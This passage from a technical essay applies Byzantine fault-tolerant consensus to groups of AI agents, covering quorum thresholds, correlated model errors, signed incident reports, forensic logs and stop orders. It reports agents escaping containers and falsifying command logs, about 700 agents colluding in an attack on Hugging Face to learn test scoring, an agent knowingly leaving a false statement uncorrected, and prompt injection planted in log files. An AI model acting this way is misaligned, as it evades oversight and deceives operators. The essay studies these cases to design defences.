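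An attacker who controls the model but cannot reach the key can still get a false "confirm" signed. But the program signs only one vote per question, so the agent cannot equivocate. It therefore behaves like an agent that follows the protocol but is mistaken, and a group can tolerate more of these than agents that equivocate, as the thresholds below show.

This protection fails if the model can tamper with the signing program. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI that broke out of their containers, the isolated environments in which they ran, and replaced part of the software that executed their commands. Their logs could then show one command while a different one ran. About 7% of the transcripts contained such falsified entries, although all the ones the investigators found were small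 tests. The signing program should therefore be on a machine where the agent cannot run commands, or in a hardware module like the trusted counters described earlier.

### Adding and removing members

A change in membership is dangerous if some agents use the old list while others use the new one. Suppose a group of four, with a quorum of three, grows to seven, with a quorum of five. Agents 1 and 2 have not yet heard about the change, and Agent 3 is faulty. Under the old list, Agents 1, 2 and 3 decide on "stop" for position 12 of the log. Under the new list, Agents 3 to 7 decide on "resume" for the same position. The two quorums share only Agent 3, which voted for both, so a single faulty agent has caused conflicting decisions even though each list can tolerate at least one.

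The group can prevent this by making the change an entry in the log. The four old members decide, with their old quorum, that position 12 reads "add Agents 5, 6 and 7", and everyone uses the new list from position 13 onward. All correct agents then apply the same list to the same position. SQA has a similar safeguard. Each vote includes a number for the system's current state, and the gate checks the vote against the member list in force at that number. An attacker therefore cannot reuse an old approval after the system has changed.

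Removing a member also changes how many faults the group can tolerate. Without Agent 6, the six remaining members can tolerate only one Byzantine fault. If Agent 6 was hijacked, at most one other agent is, so the smaller group is still safe. But if the others expelled Agent 6 because of a false report, two of the remaining six may be hijacked, which is too many. Admitting a replacement in the same log entry that removes the suspect is safer because it keeps n at seven.

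### Copies that misbehave together

Suppose each of the seven agents has a 5% chance of being hijacked in a given month. If hijackings are independent, the chance that three or more agents are hijacked in the same month is about 0.4%. If all seven run on the same model, read the same planted text and react in the same way, that chance is 5%. In a group of 100 with f = 33, independent hijackings would practically never exceed the limit, but if all 100 were identical copies, the chance of exceeding it would still be 5%.

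An incident in July 2026 shows that hundreds of agents can join in the same misconduct. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software vulnerabilities, and launched tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work in isolation. Many had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended, and started looking for ways to cheat. Some found they could leave messages for each other in a shared software repository. According to Wijk and colleagues, who investigated it for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to find out how the test was scored.

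These agents weren't running a consensus protocol, but 700 out of 1,200 is 58%, far above the third that PBFT can tolerate. The share depends on which agents one counts. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was spreading joined it, compared with at most a few percent of all the agents launched. Most agents on the board had found it while looking for a way to cheat, so they were not a random sample. None of these percentages is therefore a good estimate of f for a different group.

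About 95% of the agents involved ran on one internal research model, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Copies of one model may well react alike to the same situation, but the agents also influenced each other. Wijk and colleagues report that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, yet joined because they expected it to help the others' research into cheating and generally tended to help their peers. Seven agents that start out independent can stop being so as soon as they talk. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also took part, which suggests that adding a second model, at least from the same developer, is not a reliable safeguard.

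Byzantine protocols assume that faulty agents cooperate perfectly. This may seem too pessimistic for language models that struggle to agree on a number, but it would be unwise to plan only for hostile agents that act alone. The July agents did not always coordinate well, but one assigned work to hundreds of others, and some risked failing their own task by running experiments to gain information for the group. These details may contain errors, because the investigators had too much material to read themselves and relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which sometimes made mistakes.

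### When correct agents endorse a false claim

In an example from the SQA paper, a database agent has to free up disk space. It finds an almost full backup volume with a folder called "active", which it assumes holds backups that are still being written. The folder actually holds the only restore points for the live database. The agent decides to delete the folder's contents, and it has permission to do so. If the other agents misread the name in the same way, they will approve the deletion, and PBFT will ensure that every log records it at the same position.

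He and Yu (2026), in *The Honest Quorum Problem*, a preprint from July, calculate how many such mistakes a vote can withstand. They add two numbers to n and f:

- e is the largest number of correct agents that wrongly endorse the same false claim.
- u is the largest number of correct agents whose support is unusable when a claim is true, because they reject it, abstain, answer too late or send an answer that the program cannot process.

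The designers choose a small probability, such as 5%, and set e so that the number of wrong endorsements exceeds e with at most that probability. They set u in the same way, so neither number is a strict maximum. The same agent can count toward both, because e concerns false claims and u concerns true ones.

A claim receives a certificate once q agents have signed it. The threshold q has to satisfy three conditions:

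- q > f + e. A false claim can collect f signatures from faulty agents and e from mistaken ones, and these must not be enough.
- q > (n + f)/2. This is the general form of the quorum condition from the first section, which rules out contradictory certificates.
- q ≤ n − f − u. A true claim must be able to reach the threshold even if all faulty agents stay silent and u correct ones give no usable support.

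For n = 7 and f = 2, the second condition requires q to be more than 4.5, so at least 5, and the third allows at most 5 − u. Therefore q must be 5 and u must be 0, and the first condition then allows e up to 2. If one correct agent answers "unsure" about a true report while both faulty agents stay silent, only four votes remain and the report fails.

With two more agents, the group can tolerate one such answer. For n = 9, f = 2 and u = 1, q must be more than 5.5 and at most 6, so q = 6. A false claim then fails even if up to three correct agents wrongly endorse it, because they and the two faulty agents have only five votes.

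| n | f | u | Possible q | Largest e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| 7 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 11 | 2 | 2 | 7 | 4 |

The same seven agents can therefore be enough for one kind of message and too few for another. For a stop order, code checks the operator's signature, so no judgement is involved and both e and u can be zero. But agents have to judge whether a series of deletions looks legitimate, and at least one of five correct agents will often be unsure. The company could use nine agents for such reports, or accept that some true reports will fail to get a certificate and go to a person instead.

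Mistaken agents matter only for the first condition, because each signs just one vote and so cannot help create two contradictory certificates. Tolerating a mistaken agent therefore takes fewer additional agents than tolerating a Byzantine one. If the designers treated every mistaken agent as Byzantine, they would need n ≥ 3(f + e) + 1, or 16 agents instead of nine for f = 2 and e = 3.

If all the correct agents share a mistake, no threshold works, because e = n − f and the first condition then requires q > n, more votes than the group has. He and Yu also prove that no rule based only on votes and signatures can exclude false certificates. Five agents could sign the same statements that Agent 6 deleted backups whether or not it did, and a rule that uses only those statements must give the same result in both cases. The group needs something else to exclude false certificates, such as a program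 that can check the claim, reliable evidence, or a justified limit on e.

### Why more copies don't help

Suppose the seven agents are copies of one model, and 2% of the false reports they receive mislead the model itself, so every copy endorses them. For the rest, each copy independently has a 10% chance of endorsing the report by mistake. The next table shows how often a false report gets a certificate.

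| Copies | Votes needed | False reports certified |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11.8% |
| 4 | 3 | 2.4% |
| 7 | 5 | 2.02% |
| 100 | 67 | 2.00% |

The first few copies help a great deal because they outvote random mistakes. After that, the rate stays at 2%, because in 2% of cases all the copies make the same mistake. He and Yu prove more generally that if the copies have enough votes to reach the threshold by themselves, the probability of a false certificate is at least the probability that they all fail together.

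The additional copies can even be harmful if they make the result more convincing. An investigator may trust a report with 67 valid signatures more than one with five, although it is hardly more likely to be true.

### Estimating e and u

Nobody seems to have measured e and u for a real group of agents. He and Yu's preprint demonstrates the calculation with invented figures for seven agents and f = 1. For seven copies of one model, they assume e = 5 and u = 2, which would require q to be at least 7 and at most 4, so no threshold works. For seven agents on three model families, they assume e = 2 and u = 1, and q = 5 works. The example shows what diversity would achieve if it reduced e and u by that much, but it isn't evidence that diversity does reduce them.

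To measure e, the company would collect false reports and count how many agents endorse each one. If no more than two agents endorse any of 59 independently chosen false reports, the company can be 95% confident that this limit fails for at most 5% of such reports. To show with the same confidence that it fails for at most 0.1%, the company would need about 3,000 reports without a single failure. For one in a million, it would need about three million.

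The result applies only to reports like the ones in the test. An attacker looks for a report that misleads as many agents as possible, so e under attack may be much higher than the measured value. He and Yu suggest including poisoned evidence and planted instructions in the tests. If an attacker can influence agents during the run, He and Yu would either assume the worst case for e or count those agents in f.

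Estimates also go out of date. He and Yu recommend repeating the measurement after about 30 days, and immediately if the model, its tools or its sources change. Because a provider can update a model without notice, they propose continuously running a fixed set of test cases to detect such changes. Once the estimates expire, the group would fall back on a stricter threshold or ask a person.

The preprint's three conditions follow directly from counting votes. Their practical value depends on how well e and u can be estimated, and the estimates will probably be least reliable for rare attacks, where they matter most.

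### Different models as a remedy

One way to reduce the mistakes that copies share is to use different models. In *A Byzantine Fault Tolerance Approach towards AI Safety*, deVadoss and Artzt (2025) propose 3f + 1 AI modules that process the same input and vote on the result. They say the modules should differ in architecture, training data and hardware, and ideally come from several vendors, so that a single flaw doesn't affect them all. They cite the Space Shuttle, which had four computers that voted on results and a fifth, independent one as a backup.

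In an example from deVadoss and Artzt, five modules in a self-driving car classify an object on the road. Four classify it as a harmless plastic bag and outvote the fifth, which classifies it as a person and votes to brake, so the car drives on. deVadoss and Artzt assume that the fifth module is wrong. If it is right and the other four share a mistake, the vote overrules the only module that could have prevented an accident.

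N-version programming, a decades-old technique, involves writing several versions of a program and having them vote on the output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such versions fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions from the same specification, and each version processed one million test inputs. The individual versions were very reliable, but more than one failed on 1,255 of the inputs, far more than expected if failures were independent. Some inputs were harder than others, so programmers working separately made mistakes on the same ones.

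Language models probably have more in common than those programs did, because their developers train them on much of the same text. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared over 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models with the same provider or architecture had more errors in common. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different providers, so choosing the best model from each vendor may bring less diversity than it seems to. He and Yu cite one study in which majority votes among language models stopped improving earlier than they would have with independent errors, and another in which mixing models made generated code more robust, although the models still tended to make similar errors.

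#### An experiment with mixed panels

SQA is one of the few systems that tests diversity on decisions like those of the seven agents. It sends each proposed change to a panel of two to seven agents, depending on the change's risk. The panel's agents run on different models and have different roles, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. Code adds up the approvals, weighted by each agent's past reliability, and certain reviewers can veto a change. In the test, 120 unsafe changes went through five runs each, and the table shows how many were approved.

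| Who decides | Unsafe changes approved |
|---|---|
| The agent that proposed the change | 18.5% |
| A panel of copies of one model | 21.0% |
| The full SQA panel | 0.3% |
| SQA without its diversity rules | 6.9% |
| SQA with the same general role for every agent | 14.8% |
| SQA without vetoes | 3.7% |

The panel of copies did no better than a single agent. He and Yu also simulated the panels with different degrees of correlation between the agents' errors. The panel of copies would have approved 4.9% of the unsafe changes with independent errors and 21.0% with fully correlated errors. The latter figure matches the actual test, so the copies seem to have behaved almost like one agent. The mixed panel also got worse with correlation, approving 0.1% of the unsafe changes with independent errors and 8.4% with fully correlated ones.

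The experiment probably overstates the effect of diversity. All the copies ran on a small, fast model, while the mixed panel included two of the most capable models, so part of the improvement may come from better models. Using different roles also seems to have helped a lot. If so, a company that can use only one vendor could still benefit by telling one agent to check whether any backup would remain and another to check who has access. But He and Yu call the comparisons in the last three rows preliminary. They also wrote the scenarios from templates and checked the labels themselves, and 0.3% is only about two of 600 runs.

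SQA's method of choosing a panel limits the correlation between any two agents, but this doesn't determine how often many of them fail together, a weakness that the July preprint points out in general terms. Suppose three agents are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If the third is wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong, all three are wrong together a quarter of the time. If it is wrong exactly when one of the first two is right and the other wrong, all three are never wrong together. The correlation between any two agents is zero in both cases.

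### Spreading the agents across models

Diversity can still help if the designers count shared causes of failure when they choose f. If four of the seven agents run on the same model, one attack on that model can take over more agents than any threshold allows for. With f = 2, no more than two agents may share a model, so seven agents need at least four different models. The same limit applies to anything else that can bring down several agents at once, such as an administrator's account, a cloud provider or a shared tool, even if those agents run on different models.

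Shared mistakes are easier to tolerate than shared hijackings, because mistaken agents don't equivocate. With nine agents, f = 2 and q = 6, using three model families with three agents each prevents a false report from being certified because of one family's mistake. Even if all three agents in that family endorse the report and two agents from other families are hijacked, it gets only five of the six votes it needs. But if one family wrongly rejects a true report, all six remaining agents have to endorse it, so a single silent one can block it.

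These numbers are minimums, because they assume that different model families don't make the same mistake, and the measurements show that they often do. Giving agents different evidence may therefore help more than using different models. If an attacker has altered a log that all nine agents read, the agents will probably reach the same false conclusion even if their models are unrelated. The company could instead give some agents the cloud provider's record of deletions and have others check which backups still exist.

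Whatever the mix of models and evidence, a report that gets fewer than q votes should not be logged as disproved. It may be true and have fallen short only because too many agents were unsure, so a person needs to review it.

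## Incident reports: from one agent's claim to a shared record

Suppose Agent 2, which makes the backups, finds nine of them missing. The cloud provider's deletion record lists Agent 5's account, so Agent 2 reports that Agent 5 has deleted backups that were not due for deletion. The other agents must decide whether Agent 2 really made this report, whether the claim is true, and what to do about it. He and Yu separate these questions in much the same way, because agents can agree on a false claim, and acting on a true one can still do damage.

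| Decision | What the group needs |
|---|---|
| Agent 2 made this report | Reliable broadcast |
| Enough agents endorse the claim | Signed judgements from a quorum, without consensus |
| The report has failed | Consensus on when the voting ended |
| Revoke Agent 5's credentials, or restore them | Consensus on the command's position in the log |

The agents must agree on the order of commands to revoke and restore credentials, for the same reason as with "stop" and "resume", but not on the order of endorsements, which no later message can undo. They can take harmless precautions without waiting for the later decisions. For example, any agent can copy the remaining backups to a place Agent 5 can't reach as soon as the report arrives.

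### Writing and broadcasting the report

The ordinary program that handles Agent 2's messages writes and signs a report with the following fields:

- the reporter and a serial number;
- the time of the deletions and the time of the report;
- the subject, here Agent 5's account;
- the claim, worded so that others can check it: "This account deleted the nine backups listed, and none of them was due for deletion";
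- a digest of the evidence.

A digest, or hash, is a short value that a program computes from a file. Changing a single character in the file changes the digest, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same digest.

The report's subject is an account because someone else may have used Agent 5's credentials. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) asked 23 experts what a report about a compromised agent should contain. Their preliminary list includes the exact tool calls with their arguments, the identity used for each call, and the chain of delegation back to whoever started the task. They also distinguish the tools an agent could have used from those it did use. In the example, the delegation chain might show that Agent 1 had ordered a clean-up.

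A faulty Agent 2 could leave Agent 1's order out of the evidence, because the digest guarantees only that everyone sees the same selection. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may manipulate its own logs, so Agent 5, the accused, could interfere before Agent 2 selects the evidence. The evidence should therefore come from records that Agent 5 cannot write to, such as the cloud provider's.

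Agent 2 then sends the report by reliable broadcast, so it can't give different agents different versions. It could still broadcast a digest and withhold the files it summarizes. To prevent this, each agent sends its ECHO only when it holds files that match the digest. If any correct agent accepts the report, at least three correct agents have the evidence and can pass it on. Agent 5 can refuse to send an ECHO, but the broadcast succeeds without it.

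### Judging the same evidence

Each agent's model now examines the evidence and answers "endorse", "reject" or "abstain". The program signs the answer together with the digests of the report and the evidence, the version of the rules the model applied, and the current position in the log, which determines the member list. The model in He and Yu ties every judgement to its context in this way. Otherwise, a program might count five endorsements of the claim together even though two agents had seen the provider's record and three had seen a forged file.

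If Agent 6 knows something that Agent 2 left out, it can broadcast an addition to the evidence. This produces a new digest, and the agents then vote on the new version. Endorsements of the old version don't carry over. Agents can therefore contribute evidence from different sources, as the previous section recommended, and still judge the same files.

An attacker can plant instructions in the evidence itself. *A2AS* (2025) describes an attack in which someone hides an instruction in a log file, and the agent that analyses the file passes the instruction on to its peers. In the report procedure, every judge reads the same file, so one planted sentence could reach all seven models. *A2AS* recommends marking raw log text as untrusted and giving agents only read access. It would be safer still to have code extract the account names, times and file identifiers, and to show the models the rest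 only if they need it.

A faulty judge can sign a false "endorse" or "reject", or fail to answer. Two faulty judges can't certify a false report on their own, because a certificate needs five endorsements. The previous section explained how to choose this number when honest judges can also be wrong.

With seven agents, excluding the reporter from the vote can block a true report, even though it may seem fairer. If Agent 2, the reporter, cannot vote and two of the other six agents are faulty, only four reliable votes remain. An eighth agent would solve the problem.

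### From judgements to a log entry

Every judge sends its signed judgement to all the others, so no single agent can collect the votes and hide some of them. Anyone who holds five endorsements can combine them into a certificate. The record should also include the rejections. If Agent 4 rejected the claim because it had found a clean-up order, an investigator will want to know, even though the other votes were enough.

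The report and its certificate enter the log as separate entries, with the report first, so the accusation is on record even if too many agents abstain for a certificate to form. Nobody may change or remove an entry. If a faulty leader ignores the report, PBFT's ordinary timeout replaces that leader.

### Faults that messages can prove

Signed messages can prove some misconduct without a vote. If Agent 5 signs both "endorse" and "reject" for the same version of a report, anyone with its public key can check the two signatures. The proof is valid even if the agent presenting it is faulty.

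*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) extends this idea to much of what a machine does. Each machine keeps a signed log of the messages it sends and receives, and a few other machines act as its witnesses. The witnesses regularly fetch the log and replay it on a copy of the machine's software. If the copy sends a different message from the one in the log, the log proves that the machine broke the rules, and PeerReview labels the machine "exposed".

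In PeerReview, a machine that fails to answer is only "suspected", because its messages may be late. The suspicion ends when it answers. PeerReview guarantees that a correct machine never exposes another correct machine or suspects it forever.

| What Agent 5 does | What the others can establish |
|---|---|
| Signs two contradictory judgements | Proof, from the two signatures |
| Sends a READY after too few ECHOs | Proof, from its log and a replay |
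| Doesn't answer | Suspicion, until it answers |
| Reports a file missing that still exists | Nothing from messages alone; needs outside evidence |
| Deletes backups that it has permission to delete | The signed command at most; whether it was harmful needs judgement |

Haeberlen and colleagues describe a weather station that reports a light breeze as a gale. Its log can be in perfect order, and only other stations or a satellite image would reveal the error. Most incident reports about AI agents probably have the same problem.

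Replay also requires software that always gives the same output for the same input, and language models often don't. Witnesses can still check the ordinary program that calls the model if its log records each of the model's answers as an input. They can then prove that the program miscounted votes or sent a message too early, but they can't tell from the replay whether the model judged well.

The log helps when two agents blame each other, a use that *The Case for Byzantine Fault Detection* also describes. Suppose Agent 2 says it sent Agent 5 a list of protected backups, and Agent 5 denies receiving it. In PeerReview, the recipient of a message returns a signed acknowledgement. If Agent 2 has one, it can prove that the list arrived. Otherwise, it gives the message to Agent 5's witnesses, who forward it. Agent 5 must then acknowledge it or remain under suspicion.

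Each machine needs enough witnesses that at least one member of the group, counting the machine itself, is correct. For f = 2, two witnesses are enough. When Haeberlen and colleagues assigned two witnesses to each machine in a group of file servers, each server could handle only about a third of its usual load, because it also had to replay the work of two others. The overhead should be much lower for AI agents, because replay does not rerun the model.

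In a group of 1,000 agents with up to 10% faulty, each agent would need 100 witnesses to guarantee detection. If the designers accept a one-in-a-million chance that some agent has only faulty witnesses, their formula gives nine randomly chosen witnesses per agent.

PeerReview detects a fault only after its effects have reached a correct machine. Haeberlen and colleagues say that accountability alone is not enough when the damage is irreversible, such as when every copy of a file is deleted. A record of who deleted the backups helps investigators, but the company still needs a copy that no agent can delete.

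### Identifying culprits after a failed consensus

If more than two of the seven agents are faulty, correct agents may decide on different log entries at the same position, such as "revoke" and "do not revoke". Sheng, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *BFT Protocol Forensics*, study how many faulty agents investigators can then identify from the signed messages. In PBFT with signatures on every message, one correct agent's records are enough to prove at least f + 1 agents guilty after such a disagreement, provided that no more than 2f are faulty. With seven agents, f is two, so the records are enough to prove at least three agents guilty if three or four are faulty.

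In the simplest case, both decisions come from the same view. Each has a certificate with five signatures, so at least 5 + 5 − 7 = 3 agents signed both, and correct agents never sign both.

If the decisions come from different views, it is possible that no agent signed two votes in the same view. Suppose five agents committed to "revoke" under the first leader, and the next leader justified "do not revoke" with reports from five agents that they had made no such commitment. At least three agents must then have signed both a commitment and a report that contradicts it.

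Small details of the protocol determine whether such proofs exist. With the authentication codes that the original PBFT uses for most messages, an investigator can't prove any agent guilty. In HotStuff, the result depends on what each vote records about the earlier certificate it relies on. If votes include enough detail, an investigator can prove three agents guilty from one correct agent's records. If votes include only a digest of the certificate, the investigator may need records from three correct agents, and if they include nothing about it, the investigator can identify only one culprit. Sheng and colleagues also replace combined signatures that hide the signers with ones that list them. None of these differences affects normal operation, so a designer could easily overlook them.

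Seven agents on a synchronous network can tolerate three faults instead of two, but this makes investigation much harder. If a fourth agent is faulty and the group splits, investigators can prove a fault in at most one agent, even with every agent's records.

Raft and Paxos can't withstand a lying member. *CFT-Forensics* (2023) adds accountability to both protocols, so that if members reach conflicting decisions, an audit identifies at least one that broke the protocol and proves that it did. With this addition, a company that keeps its incident reports in a Raft system could at least identify a server that had lied afterwards.

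### Showing every reader the same log

An investigator asks Agent 5 for the log, and Agent 5 supplies a copy without the report about itself. PeerReview makes such changes detectable with a hash chain. The hash of entry k is

h_k = H(h_{k−1} ‖ s_k ‖ t_k ‖ H(c_k)),

where H is the hash function, s_k the entry's number, t_k its type, c_k its content, and ‖ means joining the parts together. Because each hash includes the previous one, changing entry 12 changes every hash from 12 onward. Anyone who has a signed hash of a later entry can detect the change.

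A machine could also keep two complete chains and show each to different readers. To detect this, PeerReview's witnesses collect the signed hashes that the machine has given to others and ask it for the entries that connect them. If it kept two chains, it can't produce a single one that contains hashes from both, and its signatures prove that it gave different readers different chains.

Certificate transparency has applied the same principle to website certificates for years. These certificates, unrelated to the vote certificates above, tell a browser which key belongs to a site. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates for Google and other sites. Major browsers now require proof that a certificate has gone to public append-only logs, where site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

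These logs arrange their entries in a tree instead of a chain. A program hashes each entry, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until one hash, the root, remains. To prove that a log of a million entries contains a certain report, the operator supplies about 20 hashes, and the reader uses them to recompute the root. A similarly short proof shows that a newer log contains everything in an older one, in the same order.

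An operator can still sign two different roots and show them to different readers. The readers discover this only if they compare roots, which the 2013 standard for certificate transparency recommends without specifying how. The seven agents can use their existing quorum to prevent this. If every valid root needs five signatures, two conflicting roots cannot exist for the same position as long as no more than two agents are faulty.

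Agent 5 could still show the investigator a root from before the report, so the investigator should ask five agents for their latest root and use the one for the longest log. This works because at least one of the five is a correct agent that signed the newest root.

Entering a false report or website certificate in a public log gives the people affected a chance to notice it, but doesn't make it genuine.

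### False accusations

A faulty agent can accuse others to divert attention from itself, and *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists such blame-shifting among the main threats in shared agent conversations. Without a fixed procedure, one accusation can spread quickly. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave language-model agents email accounts, chat access and control of their own virtual machines, and let researchers try to mislead them. One researcher impersonated an agent's owner and invented an emergency about a named person. The agent emailed the accusation to its entire contact list and tried to publish it on a social network for agents.

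In another case, someone planted a list of "banned members" in a document that an agent used as its rules. When asked to enforce the bans, the agent removed people from the chat server, including some of the researchers. Under the report procedure, the list would have been only a claim, and five agents would have had to endorse it before anyone lost access.

Two agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 rejected a false warning that an impostor had taken over their owner's accounts. But they checked it by asking the chat account that was supposedly compromised, which would have been useless if the warning had been true. They then treated each other's agreement as confirmation. Signed messages from the operator would be a better test. Individual cases like this don't show how often agents make such mistakes.

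An accused agent can also make things worse by believing a false accusation. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) presents *CAVE-Bench*, a test in which an agent has completed or taken over correct work and a message wrongly blames that work for a later problem. The files support the existing work, but the agent can't access the facts that would settle the matter. The right response is to leave the work alone and ask for the missing evidence.

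Mao and colleagues tested 14 recent models on up to 365 tasks. The worst model, MiniMax-M2.7, damaged correct work in 60.06% of runs. In one example, the accusation concerned a website's certificate. An agent found that no replacement existed and recognised that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway. Stronger models often did damage even after finding evidence that supported the existing work, while weaker ones tended to accept the blame before finding such evidence.

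A confession from Agent 5 is therefore weak evidence, and its "endorse" should count as at most one vote. Its program should also stop it from changing the disputed files while the others judge the report. When Mao and colleagues added a gate that could block harmful actions, damage fell by 74%. The gate used signals from the benchmark, so it might work less well in a real system, where false accusations aren't labeled.

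Even true reports can give a misleading impression of an agent. If Agent 5 has four confirmed reports in 10,000 actions and Agent 7 has one in 100, Agent 7 has the worse record. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) points out that incident records usually lack the number of actions or hours needed for this comparison. The log should include that number, especially if the group gives less weight to agents with bad records.

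### Correcting a wrong report

An error can persist even after the agent that made it notices it. *Trilemma* (2026) describes an agent that represented an employee in a shared channel where participants were dividing up work. The agent wrote that she had never done a staged software rollout, although she had said she had done two. In its reasoning, the agent recognized that the statement was false and considered correcting it publicly, but it left the message in place. Another participant later quoted the false statement, and another agent repeated it to the employee it represented.

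In the seven-agent log, a correction is a new entry that cites the old one. The original stays in the log to show why the group acted as it did. If nobody has endorsed the report yet, Agent 2 can withdraw it alone. Once a certificate exists, Agent 2's withdrawal is only new evidence, and the group has to judge the claim again. If Agent 2 could still withdraw reports alone at that point, an attacker who hijacked it could cancel every true report it had made.

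In *CoordX Types*, Hyland-Wood, Ewin and Robinson (2026) propose a system of shared records that handles time in a similar way. Whether an entry is admitted depends only on the entry itself, the entries above it in the record's tree and those it cites, so later entries can't change the result. If two valid entries conflict, the software shows both and marks the conflict. In Agent 5's case, the old certificate would still prove that five agents endorsed the claim on the evidence they had, and the correction would appear beside it.

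A correction can arrive at any time, so an agent that relies on a report for a serious action needs an agreed position in the log to determine which version is current. If the group has already revoked Agent 5's credentials, correcting the report doesn't restore them. Restoring them takes another command, which also goes through consensus.

The correction must also reach everything that relied on the report, so each later message or stored note that uses the report should include its number. Before a program passes such a note to its model, it can look up the report's current status and attach it. Otherwise, the false claim may remain in an agent's memory long after the log has been corrected.

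### Too many reports

A faulty agent can also delay true reports by filing many pointless ones. Suppose a judge needs ten seconds per report, and Agent 6 files one every second. After an hour, 3,240 reports are waiting, and a genuine report from Agent 2 would wait nine hours for its turn.

The judges can instead keep a separate queue for each reporter and take one report from each in rotation. Agent 2's first report then waits about a minute at most, no matter how many reports Agent 6 has filed. This works only with a fixed list of members, because otherwise Agent 6 could open more queues under new names.

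The group can also limit each agent to, say, three unsettled reports. If every report states the log position at which its author wrote it, a fourth signed report proves that its author broke the limit. An honest agent may discover more than three problems in an emergency, so it needs to be able to combine them in one report. Urgent cases that don't fit should go to a person.

Merging duplicates helps when several honest agents report the same deletions, because the judges then examine the evidence only once. It doesn't stop an attacker, who can change one character in the evidence to get a new digest.

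### What gets lost in summaries

Suppose Agent 2 reports that Agent 5's account deleted nine backups last night. Agent 3 summarises this as "Agent 5 deleted nine backups", although someone may have stolen the account. Agent 4 then tells a person that Agent 5 is deleting backups, even though the deletions may have stopped.

Pan and colleagues list such compressed handovers among the ways groups of agents fail. They cite a theoretical result by Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi that a chain of agents without new outside information can do no better than one ideal decision-maker with all the original information. The chain can easily do worse, because later agents can't recover details that a summary has omitted.

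Every summary should therefore include the report's number and digest, so the next reader can look up the original. The judges should always vote on the original evidence, because a signature on Agent 3's summary would prove only that Agent 3 wrote it.

Confidential evidence makes a shared record harder to build. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone could provoke an incident just to make a company disclose secrets in its report. They distinguish the evidence a company stores from the part it publishes, and suggest fixed categories instead of free text for standard reports. The shared log could contain only digests of the evidence files, with the files themselves in a restricted store. If a file is short, a reader could guess its content and check the guess against the digest, so the program that computes the digest should first add a long random value to the file.

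The company also has to decide how long to keep the files. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires operators to keep certain logs for at least six months, but an attacker who alters an agent's memory gradually may go undetected for longer. If the file has been deleted by then, the investigator can't recover its contents from the digest.

### Reports shared beyond the group

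Some systems already distribute warnings about attacks on language models. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) describes a signed feed of known attack patterns for prompt-shield, an open-source tool that detects planted instructions. The tool contains the publisher's public key, so every user can check that a pattern comes from the feed. The paper identifies no other signed feed of this kind for language models. The signature doesn't show that a pattern is correct, and because users trust a single publisher, no quorum protects them if that publisher is compromised.

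Agents also share warnings without such a system. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al.) reports that agents told each other about a suspicious request and used that information to decide how to respond. This sharing is useful if the warning is true, but it also allowed a false accusation to spread.

Nobody seems to have tested the full procedure, from a signed report to a corrected log entry, with language-model agents. A company would have to test it with its own agents before allowing a certificate to revoke credentials automatically.

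## Shutdown signals: making every agent stop

A stop order can go wrong in two ways. In a missed stop, an agent keeps working when it should have halted. In a false stop, agents halt although nothing is wrong, or obey someone who has no right to stop them. Measures against one error often make the other more likely. Escalator stop buttons have the same problem. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator in a station near Boston and was caught in the steps. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, and he died ten days later. Washington's transit authority once avoided drawing attention to its buttons because it feared pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after a rider's clothing caught in an escalator and strangled the rider.

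The company may lose its backups if the seven agents miss a stop. A false stop leaves the company with no new backups and nobody watching the logs. The company can authorise one person to stop the agents, let the agents vote, or make them halt unless someone keeps renewing their permission to work.

### One authorised issuer

In the simplest design, the human operator signs a stop order and sends it to the agents. Each agent's program checks the signature, forwards the order to all the others and then halts. This requires neither consensus nor the rounds of votes in Bracha's broadcast, because "stop" is the only possible message and agents therefore can't receive conflicting orders. Seven agents need at most 49 messages, seven from the operator and six from each agent.

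An attacker might forge an order. Perez recounts a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which a stranger changed his display name to match an agent's owner's. The agent then followed his instructions to shut itself down, delete its files and hand over its administrative privileges. A program that checks signatures would have rejected those instructions.

Serial numbers prevent an attacker from reusing last month's genuine order, as long as programs record which orders the operator has cancelled. A program also has to save a new order to disk before it halts, or the agent would resume work after a restart like the one in the first section's example.

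If the operator sends the order only to Agent 1, a hijacked Agent 1 can withhold it. Sending it to three agents is enough when at most two are faulty, but sending it to all seven takes little extra effort. The operator's program should repeat the order until every agent has returned a signed acknowledgement. An attacker who controls the network can still block the order completely.

Whoever raises an alarm also needs an acknowledgement. At Holland Park station in London in 2013, smoke filled an underground carriage and passengers pulled the alarm. Between stations, this alarm alerts the driver but doesn't apply the brakes. The passengers saw little or no response, and about thirteen of them climbed out onto the track. An agent that reports deletions and gets no reply may also act drastically on its own.

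#### Lost and stolen keys

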